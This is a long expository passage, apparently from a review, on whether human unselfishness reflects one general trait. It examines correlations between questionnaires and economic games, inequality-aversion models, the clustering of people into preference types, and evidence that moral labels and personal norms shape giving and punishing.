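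Self-reported help giving correlated with giving in the dictator game at 0.27, and self-reported moral courage correlated with protesting at 0.24. The first result looks much larger when Binder and colleagues express it as odds. Each additional standard deviation of help giving multiplied the odds of sharing by almost five, with the other two scores held constant. In their model, that raises an average person's chance of sharing from about 77% to 94%. Yet the model's predictors together account for only about 9% of the variation in whether people share.

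Self-reported punishment poorly matched behaviour in the games. People who described themselves as punishers were no more likely to fine free-riders, spent no more on doing so, and were no more likely to reject a particular unfair offer. They did demand somewhat higher offers in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.19). Binder and colleagues suspect that the mismatch is partly due to the questions, because it is hard to describe anonymous, costly punishment in one sentence without making the punisher sound hostile. They also mention Guala's suggestion that punishment of this kind may hardly exist outside the laboratory, in which case the games would have little to predict.

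The three kinds of conduct look much more closely related on the questionnaire than in the games. After correction for measurement error, self-reported helping correlated with self-reported punishing at 0.33 and with self-reported moral courage at 0.60. But self-reported helping did not predict fining free-riders or protesting in the games, and self-reported moral courage did not predict sharing. Some of the correlation between the self-reports therefore probably comes from how people answer questionnaires, for instance from wanting to seem principled. A researcher who used only self-reports could easily find a general moral trait that the same people's choices in the games would not support.

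In three of the six studies with games, participants knew that the other players were fictitious, and only three of the six paid people according to their decisions. Either condition could have weakened the correlations, though deception made no detectable difference to how well the questionnaire predicted behaviour. Results from the protest task may overstate the questionnaire's predictive power, because the same research programme designed both.

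### How broad a trait the numbers allow

Correcting for measurement error gives a rough upper estimate of the trait's breadth. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's choices in games correlated at about 0.6 with their choices six weeks later, and their own scales have reliabilities of about 0.75. This correction raises the correlation between self-reported helping and dictator giving from 0.27 to 0.40. The correlation between averaged games and averaged everyday behaviour rises from 0.28 to 0.35 if both averages have a reliability of 0.8. The Miami correlations, already largely free of random error, run from 0.14 to 0.33 in the first session. A reasonable estimate of the correlation between cooperation in games and helpfulness elsewhere is therefore 0.2 to 0.4, which is above the 0.14 that researchers find for single acts but far below 1.

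We would expect correlations of this size if a broad trait is one of several influences on each behaviour. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that a decision in a game depends on at least four things: a broad trait, a narrower one active in all such games, an even narrower one active in only some of them, and error. If the four had equal weight, a game and an everyday behaviour of similar complexity that shared only the broad trait would correlate at 0.25. Without error, they would correlate at 0.33. Low correlations are therefore compatible with a broad trait, but also with a few smaller motives that affect both games and everyday behaviour, as in Thomson's model.

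Weak measurement therefore explains part of the gap between behaviour in games and in life, and the narrowness of the trait explains the rest. Hartshorne and May were right that one act is a poor predictor of the next, but the data don't support the stronger claim that no general trait underlies cooperative acts. At a correlation of 0.3, about 60% of the people who cooperate more than average in games would also be more helpful than average outside them, compared with 50% if there were no connection. That is enough to compare groups or predict totals over many occasions, but not to judge an individual. These conclusions apply to giving, trusting and returning. The evidence on punishment outside the games is too weak to support even this much.

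## How many numbers describe a person's concern for others' payoffs

Many economists describe unselfishness with social preferences, which are people's preferences over how much money they and others receive. A model of social preferences contains a few parameters, which are numbers that can differ from person to person. A model with two parameters allows at most two dimensions of unselfishness, but one would be enough if the two parameters always rose and fell together.

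The simplest model gives each person a single weight, w, on other people's money. If the person has x and someone else has y, the person's utility (a score for how much they like the outcome) is

U = (1 − w)x + wy.

Suppose a person puts a weight of w on someone else's payoff and 1 − w on their own. They would pay up to w/(1 − w) dollars to give the other person $1, which is 33 cents if w is 0.25. A selfish person has a weight of zero and a spiteful person has a negative one. This is the purest form of a general trait, because the same number applies to every choice, but it predicts behaviour in the games badly. A dictator with a weight below 0.5 would keep everything and one with a weight above 0.5 would give everything away, so nobody would have a reason to split the money equally. Only people with negative weights would reject offers in the ultimatum game, and they would never give anything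 as dictators. Giving and punishing would therefore be clearly negatively correlated, whereas in most studies they are nearly uncorrelated.

### Being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), use two parameters. People in their model dislike inequality, but may dislike having less than someone else more than they dislike having more:

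U = x − α(y − x) if the other person has more,

U = x − β(x − y) if the other person has less.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1.

A dictator who keeps all of $10 gets a utility of 10 − 10β, and one who splits it equally gets 5. A dictator whose β is 0.6 therefore prefers to split (5 against 4), and one whose β is 0.3 prefers to keep everything (7 against 5). Each dollar given away costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so giving raises utility only if β is above 0.5, and then it does so until the shares are equal. The model therefore predicts that dictators give either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this prediction is wrong. In one experiment they cite, about 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that utility may not be linear, so that each extra dollar of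 advantage bothers people more than the last.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of $2 out of $10. Accepting gives a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting gives 0, so anyone with an α above 1/3 rejects. In general, people reject any share below α/(1 + 2α), so someone with an α of 1 rejects anything less than a third.

In this model, dictator giving depends only on β, and rejecting low offers depends only on α. Ruth, who gives but never punishes, could have a high β and a low α. Karl could have the reverse, although in the model he has a reason to punish a cheat only if the cheat has more money than he does.

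Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), express the same idea with two weights on the other person's money. The weight is ρ for someone who is ahead and σ for someone who is behind:

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy if ahead, and U = (1 − σ)x + σy if behind.

If ρ = β and σ = −α, these are Fehr and Schmidt's formulas. Charness and Rabin also allow other combinations of signs, which cover most of the motives economists had proposed.

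| Preference | ρ (when ahead) | σ (when behind) | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Only their own money |
| Simple altruism | Positive | Equal to ρ | More for others, whoever is ahead |
| Competitive or envious | Zero or negative | Negative | To do well compared with others |
| Inequality-averse | Positive | Negative | More for the poorer, less for the richer |
| Concerned with total welfare | Positive | Positive, but no larger than ρ | More for everyone, especially the poorer |

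Charness and Rabin tested these possibilities with 467 people in 29 short games. In one game, a person could take 400 points while another person also got 400, or take 375 so that the other got 750. About half chose the second option, which nobody averse to inequality would do, since it means giving up 25 points to end up 375 behind. In another game, 36 people could accept 200 points while someone else got 800, or leave both with nothing. These are the payoffs of a low ultimatum offer, except that nobody had made an offer. None of the 36 refused, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 70% of people have an α of 0.5 or more, which is high enough to refuse. People may reject low offers because of how the proposer behaved, and Charness and Rabin add a third parameter for this. But even when another player had selfishly brought about the same choice, only 6 of 58 people refused.

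Charness and Rabin also estimated the weights from 903 decisions, assuming that everyone had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes. With a single weight for all situations, the estimate was 0.21. Two weights fitted the decisions much better, with 0.42 when participants were ahead of the other person and about zero when they were behind. Setting the second weight to exactly zero made almost no difference to the fit, so one number would be enough to describe the average participant. But the average can be zero even if people have opposite preferences. Half of the participants paid to help someone get further ahead of them, while in a similar choice 31% turned down a gain for the other person that would have cost them nothing.

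### Fitting the group and fitting the person

Fehr and Schmidt supported their model by comparing experiments on different people. They chose a spread of α and β that matched behaviour in the ultimatum game, then checked that it gave roughly the right amount of cooperation in other games. They also proposed the harder test of estimating each person's parameters in one experiment and using them to predict that person's behaviour in another.

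Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with students at a British university. They calculated α from the smallest share of £20 that each person would accept in an ultimatum game, and β from each person's choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and various equal amounts for both. Someone who is indifferent between keeping the £20 and both people getting £12 has a β of 0.4, because 20 − 20β = 12. The analysis covers the 61 people whose answers were consistent enough to give clear values.

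The distribution of α was very close to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, and that of β was fairly close. But α and β were uncorrelated across people (−0.03), whereas Fehr and Schmidt had expected a positive correlation. Of the 61 people, 23 had a larger β than α. How much someone dislikes being behind evidently does not predict how much they dislike being ahead, so one number cannot replace the two.

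Blanco and colleagues then used the parameters to predict four other decisions: offers in the ultimatum game, contributions to a two-person public good, and the first and second players' moves in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player responds to the first.

| Decision | People expected to make it | People who made it | Among those expected | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
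| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Cooperate after the first mover has cooperated | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the model predicts the totals reasonably well but predicts individual choices poorly. For example, it predicts that 20 people will contribute nothing, and 17 did, but only 7 of those 17 were among the 20. In the last row, far fewer people cooperated than predicted, but β helped predict who did, since people with a high β were more than twice as likely to cooperate as the rest.

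The last decision is also the only one of the four in which nobody has to guess what the other player will do. In the others, beliefs can matter as well as preferences. Someone with a high β might contribute nothing to the public good because they expect the other player to contribute little, and someone with a low β might offer half for fear that the responder would reject less. Some of the model's wrong predictions may therefore be due to people's beliefs instead of their preferences. But beliefs can't explain why 15 of the 33 people the model predicted would offer half offered less, because in the model anyone with a β above 0.5 offers half, whatever they expect the responder to do. The sample was also small, so the study would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about a third of the time.

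Still, people were consistent across these games, though mostly in ways that α and β don't capture. Cooperation as second mover correlated at 0.41 with contributions to the public good, 0.43 with cooperation as first mover and 0.49 with ultimatum offers, while β correlated at only 0.13 with contributions and with offers. Blanco and colleagues conclude that dislike of inequality would lead to the same choices as different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives need not have the others.

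### Types of people

Estimating several parameters for each person takes a lot of data, and the estimates are noisy. Researchers can instead sort people into a few types and estimate one set of parameters for each type. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) did this with 160 students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and faced the same choices again three months later. The study used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a fixed number of types and that everyone of the same type has the same preferences. The model estimates the preferences and size of each type, and the probability that each person belongs to it.

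When the students were sorted into three groups, about half were "moderately altruistic". They would pay about 15 cents to give $1 to someone who had less than they did, and 7 cents to give it to someone who had more. Another 35% to 40% were "strongly altruistic" and would pay 86 cents and 19 cents in the same two cases. The remaining 10% or so would pay to reduce the earnings of people who had more than they did, but were otherwise close to selfish. No purely selfish type appeared. Being treated kindly or unkindly generally affected students' choices less than the basic weight they put on others' money.

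After three months, 76% of the students were still in the same group, compared with about 42% expected if membership were random and the groups were these sizes. The smallest group was the least stable. In a later trust game, its members were about as trustworthy as the moderate altruists, although the estimates implied that they would keep everything.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied a much broader population. They applied a clustering algorithm to four sets of data from 1,731 people in Switzerland, collected in 2017 and 2020. Instead of choosing the number of groups, the researchers set how far a person's choices may be from the centre of the nearest group, and the algorithm finds how many groups are necessary. They found the same three types in all four datasets:

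| Type | Share of people | Towards those with less | Towards those with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 45% to 53% | Pay to increase their money | Pay to reduce their money |
| Altruistic | 30% to 42% | Pay to increase their money | Don't pay to reduce their money |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% to 24% | Mostly ignore them | Mostly ignore them |

Both studies found three types, but the types differ. The second study's largest group hardly appears in the first, and its selfish group doesn't appear there at all. This may be because students differ from the broader population. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 Germans in which about two thirds disliked inequality in both directions, and another in which young and highly educated people disliked it less than others did. The two samples also require different numbers of dimensions. Among the Zurich students, strong altruists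 placed more weight than moderate altruists on everyone's money, so a single scale describes most of the difference between these two groups, which make up 90% of the sample. In the broader population, the two largest groups both help people who have less but treat people who have more very differently, so a second number is needed to describe them.

Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, found four types of people in a series of experiments with 575 participants. Players who had earned points could take a bonus, which left the other player with nothing. The "unconditionally selfish" always took the bonus, and the "cost-sensitive" took it when it was large. The "efficiency-sensitive" chose whichever option gave the higher total, and the "harm-sensitive" gave priority to not harming the other player. If the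 bonus is 6 points and the other player would lose 4, taking it raises the total by 2, so an efficiency-sensitive person takes it and a harm-sensitive person probably doesn't.

A single weight on the other player's points could produce something similar to these four types. Someone with a weight of zero always takes the bonus. At 0.25, a person gives it up only if the other player would otherwise lose more than three times as much, which is more likely when the bonus is small. At 0.5, the person maximises the total, and at 0.7 the person gives up 6 points to save the other player 4. Lugrin and colleagues grouped people by several motives, so their types probably differ in more than this weight. The types also reacted differently when they learned how other people behaved or what others approved of, but people at different positions on a single scale could react differently too.

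### Types or degrees

A factor can summarise either distinct types of people or differences of degree, and so can a set of clusters. A clustering method divides people into groups even if there are no gaps between them, much as clothing sizes divide people into small, medium and large although body size varies continuously.

A few types can describe people well even when no distinct types exist. Suppose the weights people put on the money of those who have less are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The best division into three groups has boundaries at 0.2 and 0.4 and centres at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Any large sample would give nearly the same groups, and most people would stay in their group when tested again, since only those near a boundary are likely to cross it. The three centres would account for 89% of the variation in weights, compared with 75% for two groups and 94% for four, so adding more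 groups would bring rapidly smaller gains.

In the broader Swiss samples, the three types correctly predicted 66.5% to 72.5% of choices in new situations, while separate estimates for each individual predicted 67.9% to 70.4%. This similar accuracy is a good reason to use three types when data are limited, but it doesn't show that people come in three kinds, because individual estimates contain noise that averaging within a group removes.

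The finite mixture model assigned nearly every Zurich student to one of its three groups with near certainty, but this isn't strong evidence that people fall into distinct types either. The model estimates which of three profiles is closest to a person, and 117 choices can be enough to identify it even if none is very close. If each choice were on average 5% more probable under one profile than under another, all 117 together would be about 300 times more probable (1.05 to the power of 117). If the two groups were the same size, the model would then assign the person to the better-fitting one with more than 99% probability. Bruhin and colleagues chose three groups partly because this made the assignments clearest, but their index of clarity is undefined for a single group, so it can't test whether there are any types at all.

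People's behaviour can fall into distinct groups even when their preferences vary continuously. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people whose β is spread evenly from 0 to 1 would split in the dictator game into those who give half and those who give nothing.

One result from the broader Swiss samples seems to favour real types. When Fehr and colleagues set the required precision high enough to produce a fourth or fifth group, the new groups contained less than 2% of people in three of the four datasets. If people were spread evenly, we would expect a new group to take a substantial share of them. But the algorithm limits how far anyone can be from the centre of their group, so it may also create tiny groups for a few unusual people at the edges of a continuous spread.

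A better test would compare three models of the same choices: a few types with identical members, a continuous spread of weights, and a few types whose members differ in their weights. Researchers would estimate each model on some of the people and see which best predicts the pattern of choices among the rest. They should also run their clustering method on simulated people drawn from a continuous spread, to learn how often it wrongly finds three distinct groups.

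Repeated measurement would also help show whether people fall into types or vary by degree. If everyone in a type has the same preferences, measured differences between its members are noise. A strong altruist who seems more generous than other strong altruists in the first session should be no more generous than them in the second. If preferences vary by degree, the difference should persist. With more choices per person, the estimates should also gather around a few points if there are types, but still leave people in between if there aren't.

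In the Zurich data, individual estimates of the weights cluster visibly around the three types, but they also vary considerably within each type. In the trust game, personality and demographic measures explained 5.9% of the variation in trustworthiness. Adding predictions based on types raised this to 34.9%, and adding individual estimates raised it to 37.4%. The last increase is small but statistically significant, so some of the variation within types is real. A student halfway between the two altruistic types might pay about 43 cents to give $1 to someone with less, but a model with only types would have to predict about 15 or 86 cents.

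## Caring about payoffs or about doing what is right

Social preferences depend only on payments, so they can't explain why wording sometimes changes what people do. In 2017, Eriksson and colleagues let one group of ultimatum game responders turn down an offer by "rejecting the proposer's offer" and another group by "reducing the proposer's payoff". In both groups, turning down the offer left both players with nothing, but the first group demanded higher offers. Capraro and Perc note that people also considered reducing a payoff morally worse than rejecting an offer.

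Adding an option that few people want can also change behaviour. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe an experiment by John List in which dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and dictators could give recipients up to $5. About 70% gave something. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Someone who cares only about the final payments and prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing would still prefer it when taking is possible. People may have changed their choices because giving nothing seems less mean when they could have taken money.

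Capraro and Perc explain such results with the moral preference hypothesis, which holds that people want to follow their personal norms in addition to any concern for the payments. They apply it to giving, cooperating, telling the truth, repaying trust and punishing unfairness. To support so broad a claim, researchers need to show both that changing a label changes people's choices and that the people who respond to moral labels are the same people who share and cooperate when there are no labels.

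### The trade-off game

In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) tested this with the trade-off game, in which one player chooses between two sets of payments for themselves and two others. The equitable option pays everyone 13 cents. The efficient option pays the chooser 15 cents, another player 23 cents and the third 13 cents, raising the total from 39 to 51 cents. It isn't obvious which option is right, because one is equal and the other makes two people richer and nobody poorer.

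The researchers worded the same choice in two ways to test what motivates generous people. In the "give" version, everyone starts with 13 cents and the chooser can "be nice" by switching to the efficient payments. In the "equalise" version, the players start with the efficient payments and the chooser can "be nice" by restoring equality. If generous people share and cooperate because they dislike inequality, they should favour the equal payments in both versions. If they want to increase the total, they should favour the efficient payments in both. If they want to do what is right, they should choose whichever option is labelled "nice".

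In the first study, 498 Americans recruited online played the trade-off game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the give version, 5.6% chose the equitable option, compared with 47.2% in the equalise version. The second study (379 people) replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a dictator game, where expectations about the other player can't matter. The third study (263 people) replaced the word "nice" with "more generous" or "more fair".

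The sixth study (275 people) addressed the possibility that some people might have chosen the nice option in the trade-off game simply because they like to act, since that option had always meant changing the starting payments. Capraro and Rand used a dictator game in which both players started with 5 cents and the dictator could take from the other, so the unselfish choice was to do nothing. The table shows how unselfish people were in the other game, grouped by their choice in the trade-off game.

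| Study and measure | Equalise version, chose equitable | Equalise version, chose efficient | Give version, chose equitable | Give version, chose efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: share who cooperated | 49.1% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| 2: share of money given | 40.1% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| 3: share given, "fair" and "generous" labels | 36.7% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| 6: share left to the other player | 39.6% | 14.2% | 8.9% | 26.7% |

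In every row, people who chose the favourably labelled option were more unselfish in the other game, whichever option had that label. A stable dislike of inequality can't explain the result in the give version, and a stable wish to increase the total can't explain the result in the equalise version. However, very few people chose the equitable option in the give version. Only about 14 did in the first study, and the difference in cooperation there could be due to chance. The corresponding differences in the other three studies were statistically significant.

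The remaining two studies examined how the labels work. In the fourth, 369 people read the instructions and reported which choice was morally right. In the equalise version, 77% picked the equitable option, and in the give version 86% picked the efficient one. Large majorities also considered it right to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (81%) and to give half as a dictator (89%). The fifth study (496 people) tested whether the labels only affect beliefs about what most people do. Participants saw the choices of five earlier players, four of whom had chosen the same option. When most of the earlier players had chosen equality, 66% of participants chose it in the equalise version and 12% in the give version. When most had chosen efficiency, 54% and 16% still chose equality. The labels therefore affected participants' choices much more than the earlier players' choices did.

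People did not always choose the option they thought was right. In the equalise version, 77% considered equality right, but only 47% to 49% chose it in the three studies that used the same wording without information about earlier players. In the give version, where the option most people considered right also paid the chooser 2 cents more, 86% to 94% chose it. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each study, but 2 cents seems to have been enough to deter many people from doing what they thought was right.

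### Removing the chooser's own gain

Those 2 cents could also have distorted the main result. Selfish people would choose the efficient option for the extra money and keep everything in the dictator game. Tappin and Capraro (2018) pointed out in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* that this alone could make people who chose equality in the equalise version look generous by comparison. In the give version, the same behaviour would hide part of the relationship.

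Tappin and Capraro therefore paid the chooser 13 cents under both options and presented neither as the starting point. They also labelled only one option, so some participants chose between "be fair" and "Option 2", for example, and others between "be unfair" and "Option 2". They registered their analysis in advance and applied it to 784 people, who had already played a dictator game with 10 cents.

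When the label favoured the efficient option, 69% of people chose it, compared with 40% when the label favoured equality. Praising one option worked about as well as criticising the other. People who chose the favoured option had also given more as dictators. They had given an average of 3.40 cents, compared with 2.38 for the rest, when the label favoured equality, and 3.19 cents, compared with 2.53, when it favoured efficiency.

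These differences are about half as large as in the original studies. Selfishness can't be the whole reason for the drop, because removing it should have increased the difference in the version that favoured efficiency. Labelling only one option may have weakened the moral message.

Comparing the averages understates how generous the people who followed the labels were, because each group also includes people who would have made the same choice under either label. About 40% chose efficiency even when the label favoured equality, and 31% chose equality even when the label favoured efficiency. If nobody chose an option because its label made it look worse, the other 29% followed the label. Those who chose efficiency against the label had given 2.4 cents on average, and those who chose equality against it had given 2.5. For the averages that Tappin and Capraro report to hold, the people who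 followed the label must have given about 4.3 cents.

It is less clear why participants followed the label. Capraro and Rand acknowledge that the labels are cues from the experimenter about what is appropriate, but argue that this is not a flaw because they wanted to study the effect of such cues. That reasonably defends the claim that moral wording changes behaviour. But someone who mainly wants to please researchers might both follow the label and share money, without having any particular view about what is right. Capraro and Perc cite later work suggesting that the labels appeal to values people have internalised, which would make this explanation less likely.

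### A formula for moral preferences

Capraro and Perc express the hypothesis as a utility function:

u = v(payoff) + μP.

Here v is the value a person places on their own payment from an act, P is how right the act seems to that person, and μ is how much the person cares about doing right. P varies with both the act and the person.

Suppose P runs from −1 (very wrong) to 1 (very right), and v is the payment in dollars. A dictator with $10 thinks that an equal split is very right and that keeping everything is very wrong. Splitting gives a utility of 5 + μ and keeping gives 10 − μ, so this dictator splits the money if μ is above 2.5. Another dictator has a μ of 4 but thinks neither choice is right or wrong, and so keeps everything. Someone who observed only the second dictator's choice could easily mistake an unusual norm for a lack of concern about morality.

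In Tappin and Capraro's version of the trade-off game, the chooser is paid the same under both options, so v cancels out. Anyone who cares about morality even slightly (μ > 0) should choose the option that seems more right. The 71% whose choices the labels did not change may still have cared about doing right, since some of them probably had firm views about whether equality or the total payoff matters more.

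Researchers can estimate the formula by asking people how right each act seems, then testing how well the ratings predict choices after accounting for payments. This gives an average μ for the group, not a value for each person. If the formula is right, reminding people of their norms should also affect their choices. In an experiment that Capraro and Perc describe, asking people what they personally thought was morally right increased online donations to charity by 44%. Similar questions increased giving in the dictator game, and the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma played afterwards.

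Capraro and Perc are tempted to call the general tendency to do the right thing a "moral phenotype", by analogy with the cooperative phenotype. They expect it to have several dimensions, unlike the cooperative phenotype, which has one. They think giving and punishing may be uncorrelated because the two acts come from different personal norms. They add that other researchers have also divided morality into several kinds of concern, but they knew of no work linking particular norms to particular forms of unselfish behaviour.

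### How one motive can produce unrelated acts

A small example shows that Capraro and Perc's explanation is at least possible. Suppose half of all people have a μ of 1 and half have a μ of 3, whatever their norms are. People who approve of giving give an amount equal to μ, and everyone else gives nothing. Punishing works the same way. The last column shows the average product of giving and punishing, which is needed to calculate the covariance. For people who approve of both, it is the average of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3.

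| Personal norms | Share of people | Average giving | Average punishing | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of both | 20% | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Approve only of giving | 30% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve only of punishing | 30% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Approve of neither | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or 1 − 1 × 1, which is zero. Someone who saw only the amounts given and punished would find no correlation between them, even though the same motive causes every act in the population.

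The correlation between giving and punishing depends on how people's norms overlap. If half of all people approved of giving, half approved of punishing, and the two norms were independent, 25% would approve of both and the acts would correlate at 0.17. If the same people approved of both, the correlation would be 1. If nobody approved of both, it would be −0.67. The motive and its strength are the same in all these cases, so the correlation between acts is a poor guide to whether they share a motive.

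In this example, the correlation is exactly zero only if people who approve of giving happen to be slightly less likely than others to approve of punishing. But studies would often find a correlation close to zero even without that coincidence. If the measures of giving and punishing each had a reliability of 0.5, random error would reduce the correlation of 0.17 to about 0.08.

Researchers can still distinguish one motive with several norms from several separate dispositions. Among the 20% who approve of both acts, those who give 3 also punish 3, and those who give 1 also punish 1, so the correlation within this group is perfect. If giving and punishing were separate dispositions, even people who approved of both could give a lot and punish little. Researchers could ask people in advance whether they approve of each act, then correlate giving with punishing among those who approve of both.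 Real behaviour is noisy, so the correlation would be well below 1, but on the single-motive account it should be clearly higher than in the whole sample.

### Following rules and following norms

In a 2016 experiment, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used a task with no other players to try to measure how much people care about norms. Each participant guided a stick figure across a screen with five traffic lights. Each light turned red as the figure approached and green after five seconds. Participants lost money for every second they waited, and nobody gained from the delay, so the total waiting time shows how much a person will pay just to follow a rule.

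According to Capraro, Halpern and Perc's review, people who waited longer gave more as dictators, contributed more to public goods and demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game. Capraro and Perc add that these people also returned more money in the trust game. This is some of the best evidence for a single motive, because one measure predicted both giving and the rejection of low offers, which usually load on separate factors. Two behaviours can share a predictor and still load on separate factors. If waiting time correlated at 0.3 with each behaviour and nothing else connected them, the behaviours would correlate with each other at only 0.09.

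However, waiting at a red light means obeying a rule that somebody else made. A person who breaks rules for reasons of conscience might care a great deal about doing right and still walk through, so the task measures respect for rules better than it measures μ. Honesty is a useful comparison because it needs no explicit instruction. Biziou-van Pol and colleagues found that people who told the truth when a lie would have benefited both players also gave more in a dictator game and cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma.

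Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured personal norms directly. Their 250 participants rated every possible act in four games twice on a scale from −1 to 1, once for how appropriate they themselves considered it and once for how appropriate they thought society would consider it. They earned money if their rating of society's view matched the most common answer. About four weeks later, they played the four games in a laboratory in Cologne.

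Personal and social ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.76 but differed in about half of all cases. Bašić and Verrina then estimated how much weight people put on money, social norms and personal norms when their decisions stayed private. Dividing the weights on norms by the weight on money converts them into euros. The table shows how many euros would offset the difference between an act that seems completely inappropriate and one that seems completely appropriate.

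| Game | Personal norm | Social norm |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | €3.85 | €2.02 |
| Dictator game with a 40% tax on gifts | €4.53 | €3.72 |
| Rejecting offers in the ultimatum game | €3.19 | €2.18 |
| Third-party punishment | €1.44 | €1.27 |

All the figures are statistically significant except the one for social norms in the ultimatum game. People's own views therefore helped predict what they gave and what they spent on punishment, even after accounting for what they thought society approved of. Social norms mattered too, so a formula with only personal norms is probably incomplete. When participants knew they would have to stand up and read out their choices, the average weight on social norms roughly tripled, while the weight on personal norms hardly changed. The increase came from the two dictator games, with no clear increase in the ultimatum or punishment game.

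Bašić and Verrina collected the ratings weeks in advance, from people who didn't know that they would play the games, so participants are unlikely to have called an act appropriate only to justify having chosen it. Personal norms still predicted choices when the researchers excluded participants who remembered the ratings well, and when they removed each person's highest-rated acts from the analysis. Personal norms also predicted choices in a follow-up experiment where the experimenter couldn't link choices to names, so a wish to impress the experimenter is not the main explanation for these results.

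The delay can't rule out a subtler version of the objection. Someone who has always disliked unequal payments may call them inappropriate, and the rating would then be a social preference expressed in moral language. Bašić and Verrina's models include each player's own payment but not a separate concern for other people's payments, so they can't show that personal norms predict more than social preferences do. The trade-off game is stronger evidence here because changing the labels changed people's choices while the payments stayed the same.

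Neither study shows that each person has a single μ. Bašić and Verrina's weights are averages across people, so they would be the same even if one group cared about doing right when giving and a different group cared about it when punishing. To test for a common motive, researchers would need enough decisions from each person to estimate μ separately for giving, honesty and punishing, and then check whether people with a high μ for one also have a high μ for the others.

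### What if everyone did the same?

Another way to define doing right comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Economists turned this into a utility function in which people care partly about what they would earn if others acted as they do. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated the weight, κ, that people give to this "Kantian" concern. A person with no other moral or social concerns gives weight 1 − κ to the payment they expect and κ to the payment they would receive if the other player used the same strategy.

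In one of their trust games, both players get 30 points if the trustor sends nothing. If the trustor sends money and the trustee keeps it, the trustor gets 10 and the trustee 90. If the trustee gives some back, both get R, which is 50 in one version of the game and 70 in another. A trustor who is sure that the trustee will keep the money should ignore R, even if she has ordinary social preferences, because neither player will receive it.

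A trustor with a Kantian concern, who would give money back as trustee, also considers what would happen if both players sent money and gave it back. Each player has an equal chance of either role. Setting aside any dislike of being behind, the trustor sends money if

(1 − κ)(10 − 30) + 2κ(R − 30)

is positive. The first part is the loss the trustor actually expects. The second is the gain if both players behaved in the same way, and the factor of 2 appears because that gain would come in both roles, while the loss comes only in the role of trustor. If κ is 0.25, the expression equals −5 when R is 50 and 5 when R is 70. The trustor therefore sends money only in the second version, although they expect to lose the same amount in both.

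Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people make decisions in 18 games, including trust games, ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Participants also reported what they expected others to do. The researchers then estimated Kantian concern for doing right (κ), aversion to being behind (α) and aversion to being ahead (β). Among the 112 people with estimates of reasonable size, the median κ was 0.10, but it varied considerably. When the researchers sorted people into two or three types, every type had some Kantian concern and disliked being behind, being ahead or both. People seem to have this concern in addition to social preferences.

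People with a higher κ also had a higher α (a correlation of 0.43) but a slightly lower β (−0.22). If κ were a general moral motive that also made people share when they were ahead, we would expect κ and β to be positively correlated. The negative correlation may partly reflect how the model works, since κ and β can both explain why a trustee gives money back, so overestimating one tends to mean underestimating the other.

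A Kantian concern also explains only part of unselfish behaviour. If everyone gave away the same share of $10 and had an equal chance of being dictator or recipient, each person would receive $5 on average whatever the share, so the concern gives no reason to give in an ordinary dictator game. Van Leeuwen and Alger also calculate that someone with a moderate κ and no other concern for others would accept every offer in their ultimatum games. Capraro and colleagues note that this kind of morality can't explain the effects of wording, because κ applies to payments. A Kantian concern may help explain cooperation and trust, but it can't be the single motive behind both Ruth's gifts and Karl's punishments.

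### Can personal norms explain too much?

Capraro and Perc's formula can fit almost anything if researchers choose P, which measures how right a person thinks an act is, after seeing what people did. If Ruth gives, they can say she thinks giving is right, and if she stops tomorrow, they can say her norm has changed. If P can take any value for each person and each act, no choice could contradict the formula.

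Researchers can test the formula if they measure P separately or deliberately change it. Capraro and Rand predicted that relabelling the options would reverse a correlation, and the data could have proved them wrong. Bašić and Verrina collected each person's ratings weeks in advance and estimated only a few weights for the whole group. In nine of ten comparisons, the model with both kinds of norms scored better than models with only one on a standard measure that penalises extra variables.

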